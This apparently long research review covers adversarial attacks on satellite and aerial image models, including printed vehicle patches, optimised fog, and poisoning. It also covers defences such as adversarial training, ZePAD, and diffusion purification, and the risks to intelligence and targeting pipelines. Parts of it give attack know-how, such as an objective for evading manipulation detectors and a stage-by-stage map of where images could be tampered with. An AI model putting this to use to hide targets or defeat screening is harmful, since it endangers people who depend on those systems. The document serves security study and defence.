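| Car park, 60 m | White | Parked in sun | 74.6 | – |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Parked in shade | 20.8 | – |

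Du and colleagues summarise the reduction in detection score as 25 to 85%, though the largest reduction in the table is 80%. Lowering the score does not always make the detector miss the car. If the original score is 0.9, reducing it to 74.6% of that value gives 0.67, which is still above their 0.5 threshold for counting a detection. Reducing it to 20.8% gives 0.19, and the detector misses the car.

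The grey and white cars were tested in both places, and in sunlight each kept a much larger share of its score at 60 metres than at 40. This is consistent with the patch losing detail with distance, but the place, camera and printed pattern also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of height.

The attackers had the advantage of knowing the detector's weights and computing each patch on hundreds of images of the same street or car park, taken from the same height as the later test. Covering part of a car can confuse a detector by itself, but the field test had no random patch for comparison. In the digital version of the test, an optimised roof patch lowered objectness scores by an average of 71% in the side street and 88% in the car park, while a patch of random colours lowered them by 29% and 51%.

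Du and colleagues found that the strips were more effective than the roof patch in digital tests but less effective outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that the strips depend on exact alignment with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, repeats their values and has matching frame totals, so the paper should not count as a second field test.

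In their digital tests, Woo and Lee report mean average precision, a measure of how well the detector finds the cars, as well as objectness. Mean average precision was 56.2% on clean images, 20.0% with a random roof patch and 6.0% with an optimised one, so most of the drop came from having any patch on the roof. Both papers conclude that adding simulated weather during optimisation does not help, because patches made that way lowered objectness less. That conclusion depends on the measure, since the weather-trained patches were stronger by mean average precision in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons.

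### Two field tests that found no effect

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. A drone followed a Jeep around a desert property in California, mostly at 400 feet (122 metres), and recorded 22 video sequences with and without printed patches. The researchers ran the footage through four versions of Faster R-CNN, another common detector. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three were each trained further on either satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, aircraft images at 15 centimetres per pixel, or low-altitude drone footage.

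They used an attack that had worked both digitally and in print at closer range, but report that their physical patches were "entirely ineffective". They conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated.

Besides working at a different height from Du and colleagues, Hartnett and colleagues computed their patches on public datasets rather than on images of the desert site. None of their detectors had been tuned to the site either. They regard this mismatch as realistic, since many users will apply a lightly adapted model to unfamiliar terrain. Dust and glare made the Jeep harder to recognise and distorted the colours of the patches. Some of the evaluation was qualitative, and the researchers did not systematically vary the settings. Their result is good evidence that a patch made without local images can fail completely. It is weaker evidence that a patch would fail if the attacker had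 photographed the site in advance, as Du and colleagues had.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to make the simulation more physically realistic. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could reproduce, limited the decal to one flat panel of a vehicle, and removed detail too fine for the camera to record. They compared the simulated decals with a control of the same size. Restricting the decals to these printable colours made the attack stronger on three of six segmentation networks and weaker on several other models.

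The optimised pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control on any of the four detectors. Shrestha and colleagues attribute most of the raw success to the presence of an object on the vehicle. The same effect may have influenced the field test by Du and colleagues, although their digital controls suggest that optimisation contributed more there.

Shrestha and colleagues printed decals, photographed them, and detected no transfer from the simulation. They put the upper limit on the real success rate at 13.3%, which does not exclude the 12.1% that the simulation predicted, so the test is consistent both with a useless decal and with one that works about as well as predicted. For comparison, an attack that failed in all 21 of 21 independent trials would have the same upper limit at 95% confidence. An attack with a true success rate of 12.1% would fail all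 21 about 7% of the time.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) uses patches to hide aircraft and scales each patch to its target, because one small enough for a small aircraft has little effect on a large one. *CBA* (2023) places the pattern in the background beside the target. Success rates are hard to compare across such studies because nobody can reproduce the same light, weather and camera position outdoors.

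### What remains of a patch at 30 centimetres per pixel

The best commercial satellite images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution, a patch 4 metres wide is about 13 pixels across (4 / 0.3). The table gives the same calculation for other patch sizes and resolutions.

| Pattern | 5.6 cm per pixel | 15 cm | 30 cm | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' roof patch, 1.19 m | 21 | 8 | 4 | 0.1 |
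| Shrestha and colleagues' decal, 2 m | 36 | 13 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Patch of 4 m | 71 | 27 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Czaja and colleagues' largest square, 50 m | 893 | 333 | 167 | 5 |

The roof patch that worked when viewed from a balcony would cover only 4 by 3 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. A 4-metre patch is already about as long as a car and wider than most cars.

Thirteen pixels leave little room for a pattern. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, so the 4-metre patch can show no more than six alternations of light and dark in each direction. The sensor averages anything finer. Each pixel covers 900 squares of one centimetre, and if those were black or white at random, neighbouring pixels would differ by only about 4 steps out of 255. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit as

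ρ = R·g / s

where R is the number of printed elements across the patch, s its width in metres, g the size of a pixel on the ground, and ρ the number of elements that fall within one pixel. Their decal had 256 elements across 2 metres, and at 5.6 centimetres per pixel about seven of them shared each pixel. At 30 centimetres it would be 38.

In the linear example from the first section, an attacker who could edit the whole file shifted the score by 4.7 with changes too small to see. A 13-by-13-pixel patch contains only 533 colour values, counting fractions of a pixel. With an average weight of 0.001, changing every one of them by its full range would shift the score by at most 0.53. A small patch can still fool a detector, because a detector gives far more weight to the pixels around a vehicle than this example does. But a patch on a car is unlikely to change the label of a whole scene. In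 the experiment by Czaja and colleagues, success also rose with the number of pixels the square covered, and large scenes such as stadiums and shopping malls were the hardest to attack.

An oblique viewing angle reduces the number of pixels further. A satellite looking 30 degrees away from vertical is farther from the target and sees the ground foreshortened. On level ground, a pixel that measures 30 by 30 centimetres from directly overhead then covers about 35 by 40, and the 4-metre patch shrinks from 178 pixels to about 115. The attacker usually doesn't know the angle in advance, so can only choose a pattern that works tolerably over a range of angles and is somewhat weaker at each. Simulated radar reflectors also worked better when the angle was known.

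Haze further weakens the pattern. If it replaces 40% of the light from the ground with its own, the pattern's contrast falls by 40%. Compression then removes some of the fine detail left by the optics. JPEG, a common format, compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a 13-pixel patch spans only two or three blocks in each direction. None of the field tests measured the separate effects of haze and compression on a printed patch.

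An adversary who wants to keep an object hidden also has to succeed repeatedly, because a single correct detection could be enough to give it away. The best pattern in the 2018 simulation produced the wanted label 53.1% of the time. If each pass were independent, a pattern with that success rate would work on all four of four passes only about 8% of the time. Passes over the same place are not independent, so the true figure may be higher.

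### FogFool's optimised fog

In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe FogFool, an attack they call physically plausible. It blends an artificial fog pattern into a stored image and adjusts the pattern using a classifier's gradients. They computed the fog on three convolutional networks and applied it to five others. On RESISC-45, the fog changed 83.74% of the labels the five networks had originally got right. On the smaller UCM set, the rate was 51.58%.

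FogFool's gain over ordinary pixel attacks was modest. TI-FGSM, a pixel attack designed to transfer between networks, reached 76.25% and 50.60% on the same two sets. FogFool's one-point lead on UCM comes from AlexNet, the oldest network tested. Across the other four, TI-FGSM averaged 58.4% and FogFool 53.4%.

The published settings also show that the fog is less like fog than the pictures suggest. If x is the original value of a pixel and C the value of the fog mask, both between 0 and 1, the attacked pixel is

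x′ = 0.6 · (0.8·C + 0.2) + 0.4·x

Real fog hides more of the ground where it is thicker, and its brightness varies little. FogFool instead covers every pixel with the same 60% of fog and varies the fog's brightness from dark grey to white. The mask also has separate values for red, green and blue, so the optimisation could tint the fog.

Optimisation changes FogFool's fog only slightly. The attack runs for 20 iterations, each of which changes the mask by at most 1/255. Since the formula multiplies the mask by 0.48, optimisation can alter the final image by no more than about 10/255. FogFool is thus close to an ordinary perturbation with that budget, smoothed slightly and added to an image that has already lost 60% of its contrast. Most of the classifiers kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy under unoptimised fog, so most of the attack's effect comes from the small adjustment. The adjustment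 may also depend on the fog, because lower contrast should make a classifier easier to fool. Applying TI-FGSM to images with ordinary artificial fog would test this.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that smooth, fog-like patterns survive compression better than pixel noise. On ResNet50, strong JPEG compression reduced FogFool's success rate on UCM from 96.6% to 30.1%. Two standard pixel attacks fell to 28.1% and 21.6%, so most of FogFool's advantage disappeared. FogFool kept a clear lead after a smoothing filter, with a 68.3% success rate on one network against about 23% for the two pixel attacks.

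Nobody can place optimised fog in the atmosphere, because an adversary would have to control its brightness at a scale of about a metre, hold the pattern still until the sensor passed, and know the exact position of the image grid. FogFool, like CloudWeb, is therefore a digital attack that looks like weather, and the 83.74% applies only to an attacker who can edit the image file. The haze could still help that attacker, because an analyst is less likely to question a hazy image than one with visible noise.

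### Buildings that change between two dates

In change detection, a physical attacker can influence only the later image, because the earlier one is already in the archive. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on building change detection that places patches in the scene after the event of interest, so that only the later image contains them. The patches disrupt the network's map of building changes, and the attack is meant to work across different networks. As Yu and colleagues point out, it covers only one type of object and a yes-or-no decision about change, so it provides little evidence about networks that also label land cover. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has photographed these patches from the air, and "physical" may mean only that the simulated patterns could be made as real objects.

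Buildings are better targets for patch attacks than cars. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a roof 20 metres on each side covers about 4,400 pixels, 25 times as many as the 4-metre patch. A building also stays in place, so an attacker can study earlier images of it. Yu and colleagues' attacks on the later image were purely digital.

### The models under attack

None of these studies is known to have attacked a geospatial foundation model. Du and colleagues and Hartnett and colleagues tested their printed patches against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and FogFool's eight target models were all convolutional classifiers. The closest to a foundation model is CLIPSeg, one of the models in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation. It outlines objects that the user names in text and builds on CLIP, so it belongs with the general-purpose encoders. Patterns in unrestricted colours affected it more than patterns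 in printable colours, which suggests that this model would be harder to attack with real printed patterns.

Many satellite-pretrained encoders use images too coarse for small patches to work. A pattern would have to be about 130 metres wide to span 13 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image at 10 metres per pixel. The painted false cloud was larger, at 2 kilometres. Patches on vehicles are a plausible threat only to models that work with sub-metre images, such as RemoteCLIP, GeoChat and the encoder pretrained on Maxar images.

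Du and colleagues have released their code and data, so a first test on such a model would not need new flights. An experimenter could fit RemoteCLIP with a detection head and run it on images of the same cars with and without patches. This would measure only how well the attack transfers from YOLOv3, the model on which they computed the patches. Testing a patch designed for RemoteCLIP would require printing it and photographing it alongside a random patch of the same size.

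## Experiments with defences for pretrained encoders

No published study appears to have defended a geospatial foundation model against optimised perturbations. The closest experiment used small encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combined three encoders into a defence called ZePAD. On one set of images, ZePAD raised average accuracy under a universal perturbation from 22% to 78% without lowering accuracy on clean images. However, the attacker in this experiment did not adapt to the defence. In other tests, on radar and hyperspectral images, the attackers had full access to the defended networks, but each network was built for a single task.

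### Where a defence can go

When one encoder serves many tasks, its developer can add a defence during pretraining, and every user then inherits it. Users who receive a finished encoder can adapt it, clean each image before encoding it, or screen out suspicious images.

| Defence | Who can apply it | Main cost | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pretraining | The encoder's developer | Several times the training compute | Helps mainly against the kinds of change used in training |
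| Adapting a finished encoder | Anyone with the weights | Extra training, and perhaps new heads | Resistance may not carry over to other tasks |
| Cleaning the input | Anyone | A second network, run on every image | May erase real detail, and an attacker can target the cleaner too |
| Screening images | Anyone | False alarms that analysts have to check | Misses subtle or unfamiliar changes |

Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a network, looks for weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

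min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. Each of its steps takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much compute. That is practical for a small radar recogniser, but most developers of large encoders lack the compute for it.

Pretraining usually has no labels y, so the developer must also decide what the perturbation should damage. It could increase the reconstruction error or push the features away from their clean values, but neither choice guarantees that a head added later will resist attack. An encoder for several sensors would need a separate perturbation budget for each sensor. The nearest precedent may be *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021), which *ARMOR* cites among earlier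 work on radar recognition. The better-documented experiments train single-task networks adversarially from the start.

### Adversarial training on radar images

*ARMOR*, published in March 2026, combines adversarial training with compression so that a hardened network can run on a small satellite. Its developers trained three convolutional networks against ten-step attacks at a budget of 8/255. They then removed channels one at a time, choosing those that would save the most computing resources for the least expected harm, and stopped when accuracy under attack fell by more than 5% of its starting value. Finally, they stored most of the weights as 8-bit integers.

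The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images before each slash and under a 20-step attack after it. The FUSAR-Ship subset has five ship classes.

| Network | MSTAR, full size | MSTAR, compressed | FUSAR-Ship, full size | FUSAR-Ship, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6 / 75.7 | 97.5 / 73.8 | 54.5 / 42.4 | 52.8 / 40.7 |
| AlexNet | 92.3 / 75.4 | 92.4 / 73.1 | 45.0 / 39.0 | 44.6 / 39.0 |
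| Two-Stream | 94.8 / 83.8 | 94.1 / 82.5 | 52.1 / 41.8 | 51.4 / 41.3 |

Compression shrank AlexNet from 228 to 12.5 megabytes and lowered its accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. On a circuit board comparable to those used in space, a version optimised for speed classified an image in 0.49 milliseconds instead of 2.55, with 71.6% accuracy under attack.

The results do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the comparison includes no network trained without it. The low accuracy on ships, even without an attack, may have more to do with the data, because there were only 500 training images and the classes were very uneven in size.

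The attacker in this experiment had white-box access, so the defence did not depend on secrecy. However, the developers also used projected gradient descent to decide when to stop removing channels, and they report results for no other attack. The defence may be weaker against other attacks, since SRAW, which bends the image, fooled an adversarially trained radar network more often than projected gradient descent did. Corner reflectors would also change a few pixels by much more than 8/255, which this training did not cover.

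### Adversarial training on hyperspectral images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained six networks designed to classify each pixel of a hyperspectral scene, using each of four datasets. Accuracy under a 50-step attack at 8/255 rose in all 24 combinations of network and dataset, by an average of 8.9 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed on average.

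Some of the undefended networks stayed surprisingly accurate under attack. One kept 78.7% accuracy on the Pavia dataset at 8/255, whereas the photographic classifiers that Huang and colleagues tested fell to about 13% or less at 1/255. The attack may have been too weak for some of these networks. If so, the accuracies overstate their robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training left errors concentrated in one class. On Pavia, the network mislabelled pixels from several classes as meadow, and a disproportionate share of those pixels were bare soil. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can therefore predict most of the wrong labels. The errors were spread more evenly on EuroSAT and SAT-4, two satellite datasets with far fewer bands.

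They explain the concentration by the angle between the average spectra μ of two classes,

angle = arccos [ (μₐ · μ_b) / (‖μₐ‖ ‖μ_b‖) ]

which is small when the spectra have similar shapes. The attack reduced meadow's average angle to the other classes from 65.0 to 49.9 degrees, and bare soil's from 70.7 to 54.2. Their remedy, AT-HARL, gives more weight in training to classes with similar spectra and to rare classes. A third weight, as printed, increases for the class that absorbs most of the errors, which would seem to work against the method's aim.

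The table compares ordinary adversarial training with AT-HARL on a ResNet-18. AutoAttack is the combination of attacks that Huang and colleagues also used.

| Dataset | Training | Clean (%) | Gradient descent, 50 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | Ordinary adversarial | 97.1 | 75.3 | 72.9 |
| Pavia | AT-HARL | 97.9 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| Salinas | Ordinary adversarial | 87.2 | 86.4 | – |
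| Salinas | AT-HARL | 89.4 | 87.7 | – |
| Houston | Ordinary adversarial | 92.5 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| Houston | AT-HARL | 94.9 | 52.0 | 31.6 |
| Washington | Ordinary adversarial | 88.1 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| Washington | AT-HARL | 98.0 | 89.9 | 89.5 |

AT-HARL's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. On Houston, its accuracy was 87.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack but 31.6% under AutoAttack. Its lead over ordinary adversarial training was almost 18 points under gradient descent and only four under AutoAttack. These were white-box attacks on the defended network.

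Zhang and colleagues found that training against a single-step attack instead of a five-step one cut compute by about two-thirds but lowered accuracy under the 50-step attack by an average of 14.9 points across the four datasets.

In another of their comparisons, training the network on clean images before adversarial training lowered its accuracy under the 50-step attack on all four datasets, including a drop from 75.3% to 37.0% on Pavia. A geospatial foundation model has also learned from clean images, so making it robust afterwards might be harder than it seems. The parallel is loose, however, because the clean training in this experiment used one small labelled dataset rather than a large, varied archive.

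### Adapting a finished encoder

Fine-tuning an encoder on perturbed images can change its features so much that existing heads stop working. FARE, a method described in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), is designed to prevent this. It freezes a copy E₀ of the original encoder and trains another copy E to give a perturbed image the features that E₀ gives the clean one. In its usual form, it minimises

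max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²

FARE needs no labels, and users may be able to keep their existing task heads because the features should stay close to the originals. The 2026 paper applied FARE to world models, which predict how an environment will change, and found that fine-tuning on images from the task itself was important, whereas the original FARE study had found ImageNet good enough. If satellite encoders behave like world models, a developer may need to fine-tune separately for each sensor or task, and would lose part of the advantage of a shared encoder.

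A user can also defend an encoder by adapting very few of its parameters. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model that outlines objects. It splits weight matrices into a product UΣVᵀ, keeps U and V fixed, and trains only the diagonal entries of Σ. Adapting 512 numbers this way improved the overlap with the true regions by at least 15% under various attacks. Almost any user has the resources to apply this method, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone has tried it on an encoder pretrained on satellite images.

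The earlier remote-sensing defences that Li and colleagues review protect scene classifiers and object detectors, and *GeoThreat* cites a scene classifier that combines adversarial training with image reconstruction. The closest case of adversarial fine-tuning may be *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025). It presents two lightweight ways to make dehazing transformers more robust, and reports good results on clean and attacked remote-sensing images that differ from the training data. These transformers restore images rather than supply features for other tasks.

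### ZePAD against downstream-agnostic attacks

ZePAD fine-tunes two public encoders, pretrained with different self-supervised methods, on perturbed images. The fine-tuning loss penalises wrong labels and keeps the distances between perturbed images similar to those between clean ones. ZePAD trains a third encoder only on the user's own clean images.

Each encoder has its own head. If mᵢ is the highest class probability from head i, ZePAD weights that head's answer in proportion to

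cᵢ = mᵢ · e^{3(mᵢ − 0.5)}

so a head that is 90% confident counts about six times as much as one that is 50% confident. The idea is that the third encoder will be more confident on clean images, and the two hardened encoders on attacked ones.

The main test used AdvEncoder, the universal attack described earlier, at 10/255. The table gives average accuracy for 11 ResNet18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR10. Accuracy on clean images is before each slash, and accuracy on attacked images is after it.

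| Task | No defence | ZePAD, fine-tuned on the task's images | ZePAD, fine-tuned on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs | 93.3 / 22.4 | 93.6 / 78.3 | Same as previous column |
| STL10, animals and vehicles | 82.6 / 52.0 | 82.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 73.2 |
| ANIMALS10, animals | 88.5 / 54.2 | 98.1 / 88.5 | 92.1 / 73.9 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 79.2 / 17.2 | 94.5 / 74.9 | 83.3 / 55.0 |
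| ImageNet20, 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1 / 33.2 | 73.4 / 62.5 | 65.3 / 51.3 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 66.4 / 13.1 | 94.6 / 87.0 | 77.1 / 59.5 |

The last column matters most for a shared encoder because it shows how much one round of fine-tuning protects other tasks. Accuracy under attack was well above the undefended level, but it was 20 points lower on traffic signs and 27 points lower on house numbers than after fine-tuning on the task's own images. Overhead scenes differ from CIFAR10 at least as much as traffic signs do, so a defence tuned on photographs is unlikely to transfer to them fully.

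Lei and colleagues say ZePAD defends an encoder with "zero sacrifice", because accuracy on clean images stayed the same or improved. The large improvements probably come from letting ZePAD learn from the task's images while the undefended encoder stayed frozen. On CIFAR10, which the undefended encoders had already seen in pretraining, the gain was only 0.2 points. A fairer comparison would also fine-tune the undefended encoder on the task.

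The comparison with earlier defences has a similar problem. For one encoder pretrained on ImageNet and tested on STL10, ZePAD reached 82.1% accuracy on clean images and 73.3% under attack. Gen-AF, a 2024 method that also fine-tunes encoders adversarially, reached 68.7% and 62.3%. The ZePAD paper's introduction gives clean accuracy before Gen-AF as 82.0%, but its main results give 66.1% for the undefended encoder. If the higher figure is correct, ZePAD preserved clean accuracy rather than raised it.

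About 60% of the method's gain in accuracy under attack on ANIMALS10 came from adding encoders. Accuracy was 35.5% with one undefended encoder, 59.4% with three encoders and no adversarial training, and 74.7% with the full method. The attacker had not computed the pattern on the added encoders, so this part of the gain could disappear if the attacker computed a pattern against all three.

No experiment tested such an attacker. The hardest setting, which Lei and colleagues call white-box, gives the attacker the public versions of the two encoders but not their fine-tuned weights, the third encoder or the heads. On four of the six datasets, average accuracy under attack was higher in this setting than in the easier one. Extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker, so AdvEncoder probably used it poorly, although the two settings also used different pairs of encoders.

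An attacker could use the published code to fine-tune similar encoders, train a substitute for the third, and optimise one pattern against the whole group. Unlike the threat-image attack, none of the five attacks in the study aimed for a chosen label. The defence was also weaker against a larger perturbation budget. Average accuracy over five encoders fell from 79.5% at 10/255 to 57.8% at 16/255, the budget that Bai and colleagues used on aerial scenes.

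ZePAD used 2.3 times as much memory as a single ResNet18 and took about 30% longer per image. Three copies of a large transformer would need even more memory and time. ZePAD also requires the user to have a second suitable public encoder.

Lei and colleagues also tried CLIP in place of the small hardened encoders, and accuracy under attack rose to between 80% and 97% on three datasets. The attack appears to have used patterns from the small encoders, so this result is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who starts from CLIP, as one targeting RemoteCLIP or GeoChat probably would.

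### Cleaning the input

Cleaning is attractive for a shared encoder because it leaves the encoder and all its heads unchanged. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposes cleaning images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. The defender adds random noise to the suspect image and lets the model remove it. In the usual form, the noisy image is

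x_a = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · n

where n is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. If a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise is about five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. As in the linear example, stronger noise alone does not neutralise the attack. The protection has to come from the restoration step, in which the model replaces fine detail with its own estimate.

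*Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) adapts this approach to overhead images. It pretrains a diffusion model on the same remote-sensing dataset that the defended network uses, and aims to remove perturbations from many kinds of attack with that one model. It argues that adversarial training often fails against attacks not seen in training.

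Restoration can also remove real detail, such as a building that fills only one pixel. A new sensor or an unfamiliar region may require a new diffusion model. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can optimise through it by averaging the gradient over several random noise patterns. It is unconfirmed whether the 2023 defence was tested against such an attacker, and it is not known to have protected any geospatial foundation model.

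### Screening for manipulated images

Screening leaves the image unchanged and warns the user that someone may have altered it. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) compared 20 architectures as detectors of manipulated satellite images. The test set contained authentic images and images manipulated with content from generative models, adversarial patches or small pixel changes. Some of the detectors had been pretrained on Earth-observation data, but the study proposes no defence for the detectors themselves.

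The detectors most often failed to distinguish authentic images from those with subtle pixel changes, the kind of attack that most threatens a shared encoder. Patches and generated content were generally easier to recognise when the test images resembled the training images. The detectors performed worse on new variants of the manipulations and on images from other sources, so a good benchmark score does not guarantee reliable screening in practice.

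ZePAD can also screen images with a simple rule, which flags an image if the hardened encoders are more confident than the clean one by over 0.1. Averaged over the 11 encoders, the rule was right for 82.5% of images on CIFAR10 but only 63.9% on SVHN. Lei and colleagues did not train the rule to recognise attacks, and they tested it only against AdvEncoder.

Even a much better detector would produce many false alarms, because manipulated images are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images are manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones. It would flag nine or ten manipulated images and about 500 authentic ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. Zaveri and Maiya used equal numbers of manipulated and authentic images, which is useful for comparing detectors but hides this problem.

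An attacker who has a copy of the detector can also include it in the optimisation, by maximising

L_task(x + δ) − λ · D(x + δ)

where D is the detector's score for manipulation and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding it. If the detector uses a public encoder, the attacker already has most of what this calculation requires. Unlike a comparison with a second sensor, such a detector examines only the file that the attacker has altered.

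## Intelligence and targeting pipelines that use overhead imagery

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government and armed forces. Its software finds vehicles, ships and other objects, and military staff use the results when choosing targets. An adversary would gain far more from making this software miss a missile launcher than from spoiling a crop map. However, there appears to be no public record of anyone using an optimised perturbation against an imagery system in a conflict, and NGA does not appear to have said publicly that it uses a geospatial foundation model in operations. The danger from such an attack depends largely on whether a person looks at the images in which the software found nothing.

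### Maven and the models inside it

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. NGA took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. According to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the software now detects and labels objects in images and video, and NGA feeds the detections into several other platforms. Maven had 20,000 active users across more than 35 tools by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). Bredenkamp (2026), NGA's director, told Congress that analysts use such software to sort images and quickly produce intelligence from them. She expects the volume of data reaching NGA to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

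None of these sources identifies the encoders inside Maven. Bredenkamp's predecessor, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the number of models had grown a great deal because NGA can tailor each to a different situation, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. That sounds more like specialised detectors than one foundation model, although many detectors can share an encoder.

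NGA also wants general-purpose AI from industry. MeriTalk (2025) reported that in May 2025 the agency was starting to train the best commercial models on its own archive of reports, which suggests language models rather than image encoders. A year later its deputy director, Brett Markham, said that NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). If a supplier starts from public weights, an attacker has grey-box access to the resulting model. Whether any of NGA's suppliers do this is unconfirmed.

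Some announcements describe plans rather than working systems. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NGA asked companies how they would extract map features from images automatically, but a request for information does not commit the agency to anything. In China, researchers have described a system in which a language model splits a request about a port into ship detection, vessel classification, dock analysis and traffic prediction, then runs a tool for each. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) reports that the system flagged ships without human intervention. If an attack hid a ship from the detection tool, the later tools would have no record of the ship to correct. Whether Chinese forces use the system is unconfirmed.

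Official tests may already cover attacks of this kind, but the published descriptions do not show that they do. According to NGA (2024), its accreditation scheme for computer vision models, AGAIM, evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures, but a developer could have sound procedures without having run a gradient attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded defences against deceptive inputs through its GARD programme and set up another programme, SABER, to test battlefield AI by attacking it. Neither programme is known to have published a test of a geospatial foundation model.

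### Who could alter an image

Many parties handle a satellite image before it informs a targeting decision. For each stage, the table lists who could interfere, what they could do without any knowledge of the model, and what they would need for an optimised attack.

| Stage | Who could interfere | Without knowledge of the model | For an optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A data supplier, a labelling contractor or an intruder | Mislabel images at random | Some idea of how the developer trains the model |
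| The scene | Whoever controls the ground | Hide objects or set up decoys | A surrogate, and the likely angle, light and resolution |
| Sensor and downlink | Someone with a jammer, or an intruder in the satellite's systems | Block or degrade images | The encoder or a surrogate, and all later processing |
| Processing and archive | An insider, a commercial supplier or an intruder | Delete an image or substitute an old one | The encoder or a surrogate, and any processing still to come |
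| Detection | An insider or an intruder | Delete detections | The encoder, which the attacker may be able to copy |
| Review and targeting | An insider or an intruder | Change a report or a coordinate | Not applicable |

To attack a model during training, an attacker needs to get altered images or labels into the training data. NGA (2025) reports that it shares nearly 200 terabytes of unclassified commercial imagery, including radar images from Capella, ICEYE and Umbra, with more than 200 users in government, industry and universities, who can build and train models on it. Bishoff and colleagues altered 10% of the images in their experiment, and doing the same to NGA's store of 1.4 million images would mean changing 140,000. A more realistic target is a small labelled set for one rare type of object. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project* began from the observation that little is known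 about how vulnerable satellite-image models are to such attacks.

Optimised attacks are weakest when the adversary can alter only what is on the ground, because printed patterns have mostly failed in overhead imagery and a patch on a vehicle covers few pixels in a satellite image.

Editing image data in transit from the satellite would give an attacker finer control, but the attacker would first have to break into a protected system. UNIDIR's *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (2025) lists cyber disruption of satellite control systems among the growing threats in space. States have attacked satellite services in war. According to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*, an attack knocked tens of thousands of satellite modems offline across Ukraine and Central Europe hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That attack disabled communications equipment, however,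 and changing pixel values in an intelligence image without anyone noticing is a different and probably harder task.

Ground stations then correct sensor errors in the raw data, align the images with a map, resample and compress them, and cut them into tiles. A perturbation added before these steps has to survive all of them. GeoThreat's perturbations apparently still worked after GeoChat enlarged the images, but strong JPEG compression removed most of FogFool's effect. An attacker with access to the archive of processed images avoids this difficulty.

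A digital signature would expose most tampering with image files. The satellite operator computes a short code from the pixel values and a secret key, and changing any pixel even slightly makes the code invalid. Legitimate processing also changes the pixels, so each processing step has to check the old signature and issue a new one. Signatures do not help if the supplier is dishonest, if an intruder controls a computer that signs images, or if the deception is in the scene itself.

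Someone who can edit files could also replace today's image with one from last month, before the launcher arrived. This requires no model and hides the launcher from the analyst as well as the software. However, shadows, snow or ships in the old image may contradict other sources. A perturbation preserves these details in the current image but leaves the launcher visible to the analyst. It is therefore most useful where people rely on software to search the image and use the rest of the scene for other purposes.

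### When an analyst sees the image

Accounts differ on how much analysts check machine output, a safeguard people often cite in response to warnings about adversarial images. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that American analysts still scan most images by hand and treat machine output as advice. Her information dates from January 2026. In June, according to MeriTalk, Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA said that the first thing an analyst does with an image is run computer vision on it. Pierson argues for faster automation, so she has reason to stress how little there is, while serving officials have reason to stress their progress. Practice may also vary between offices.

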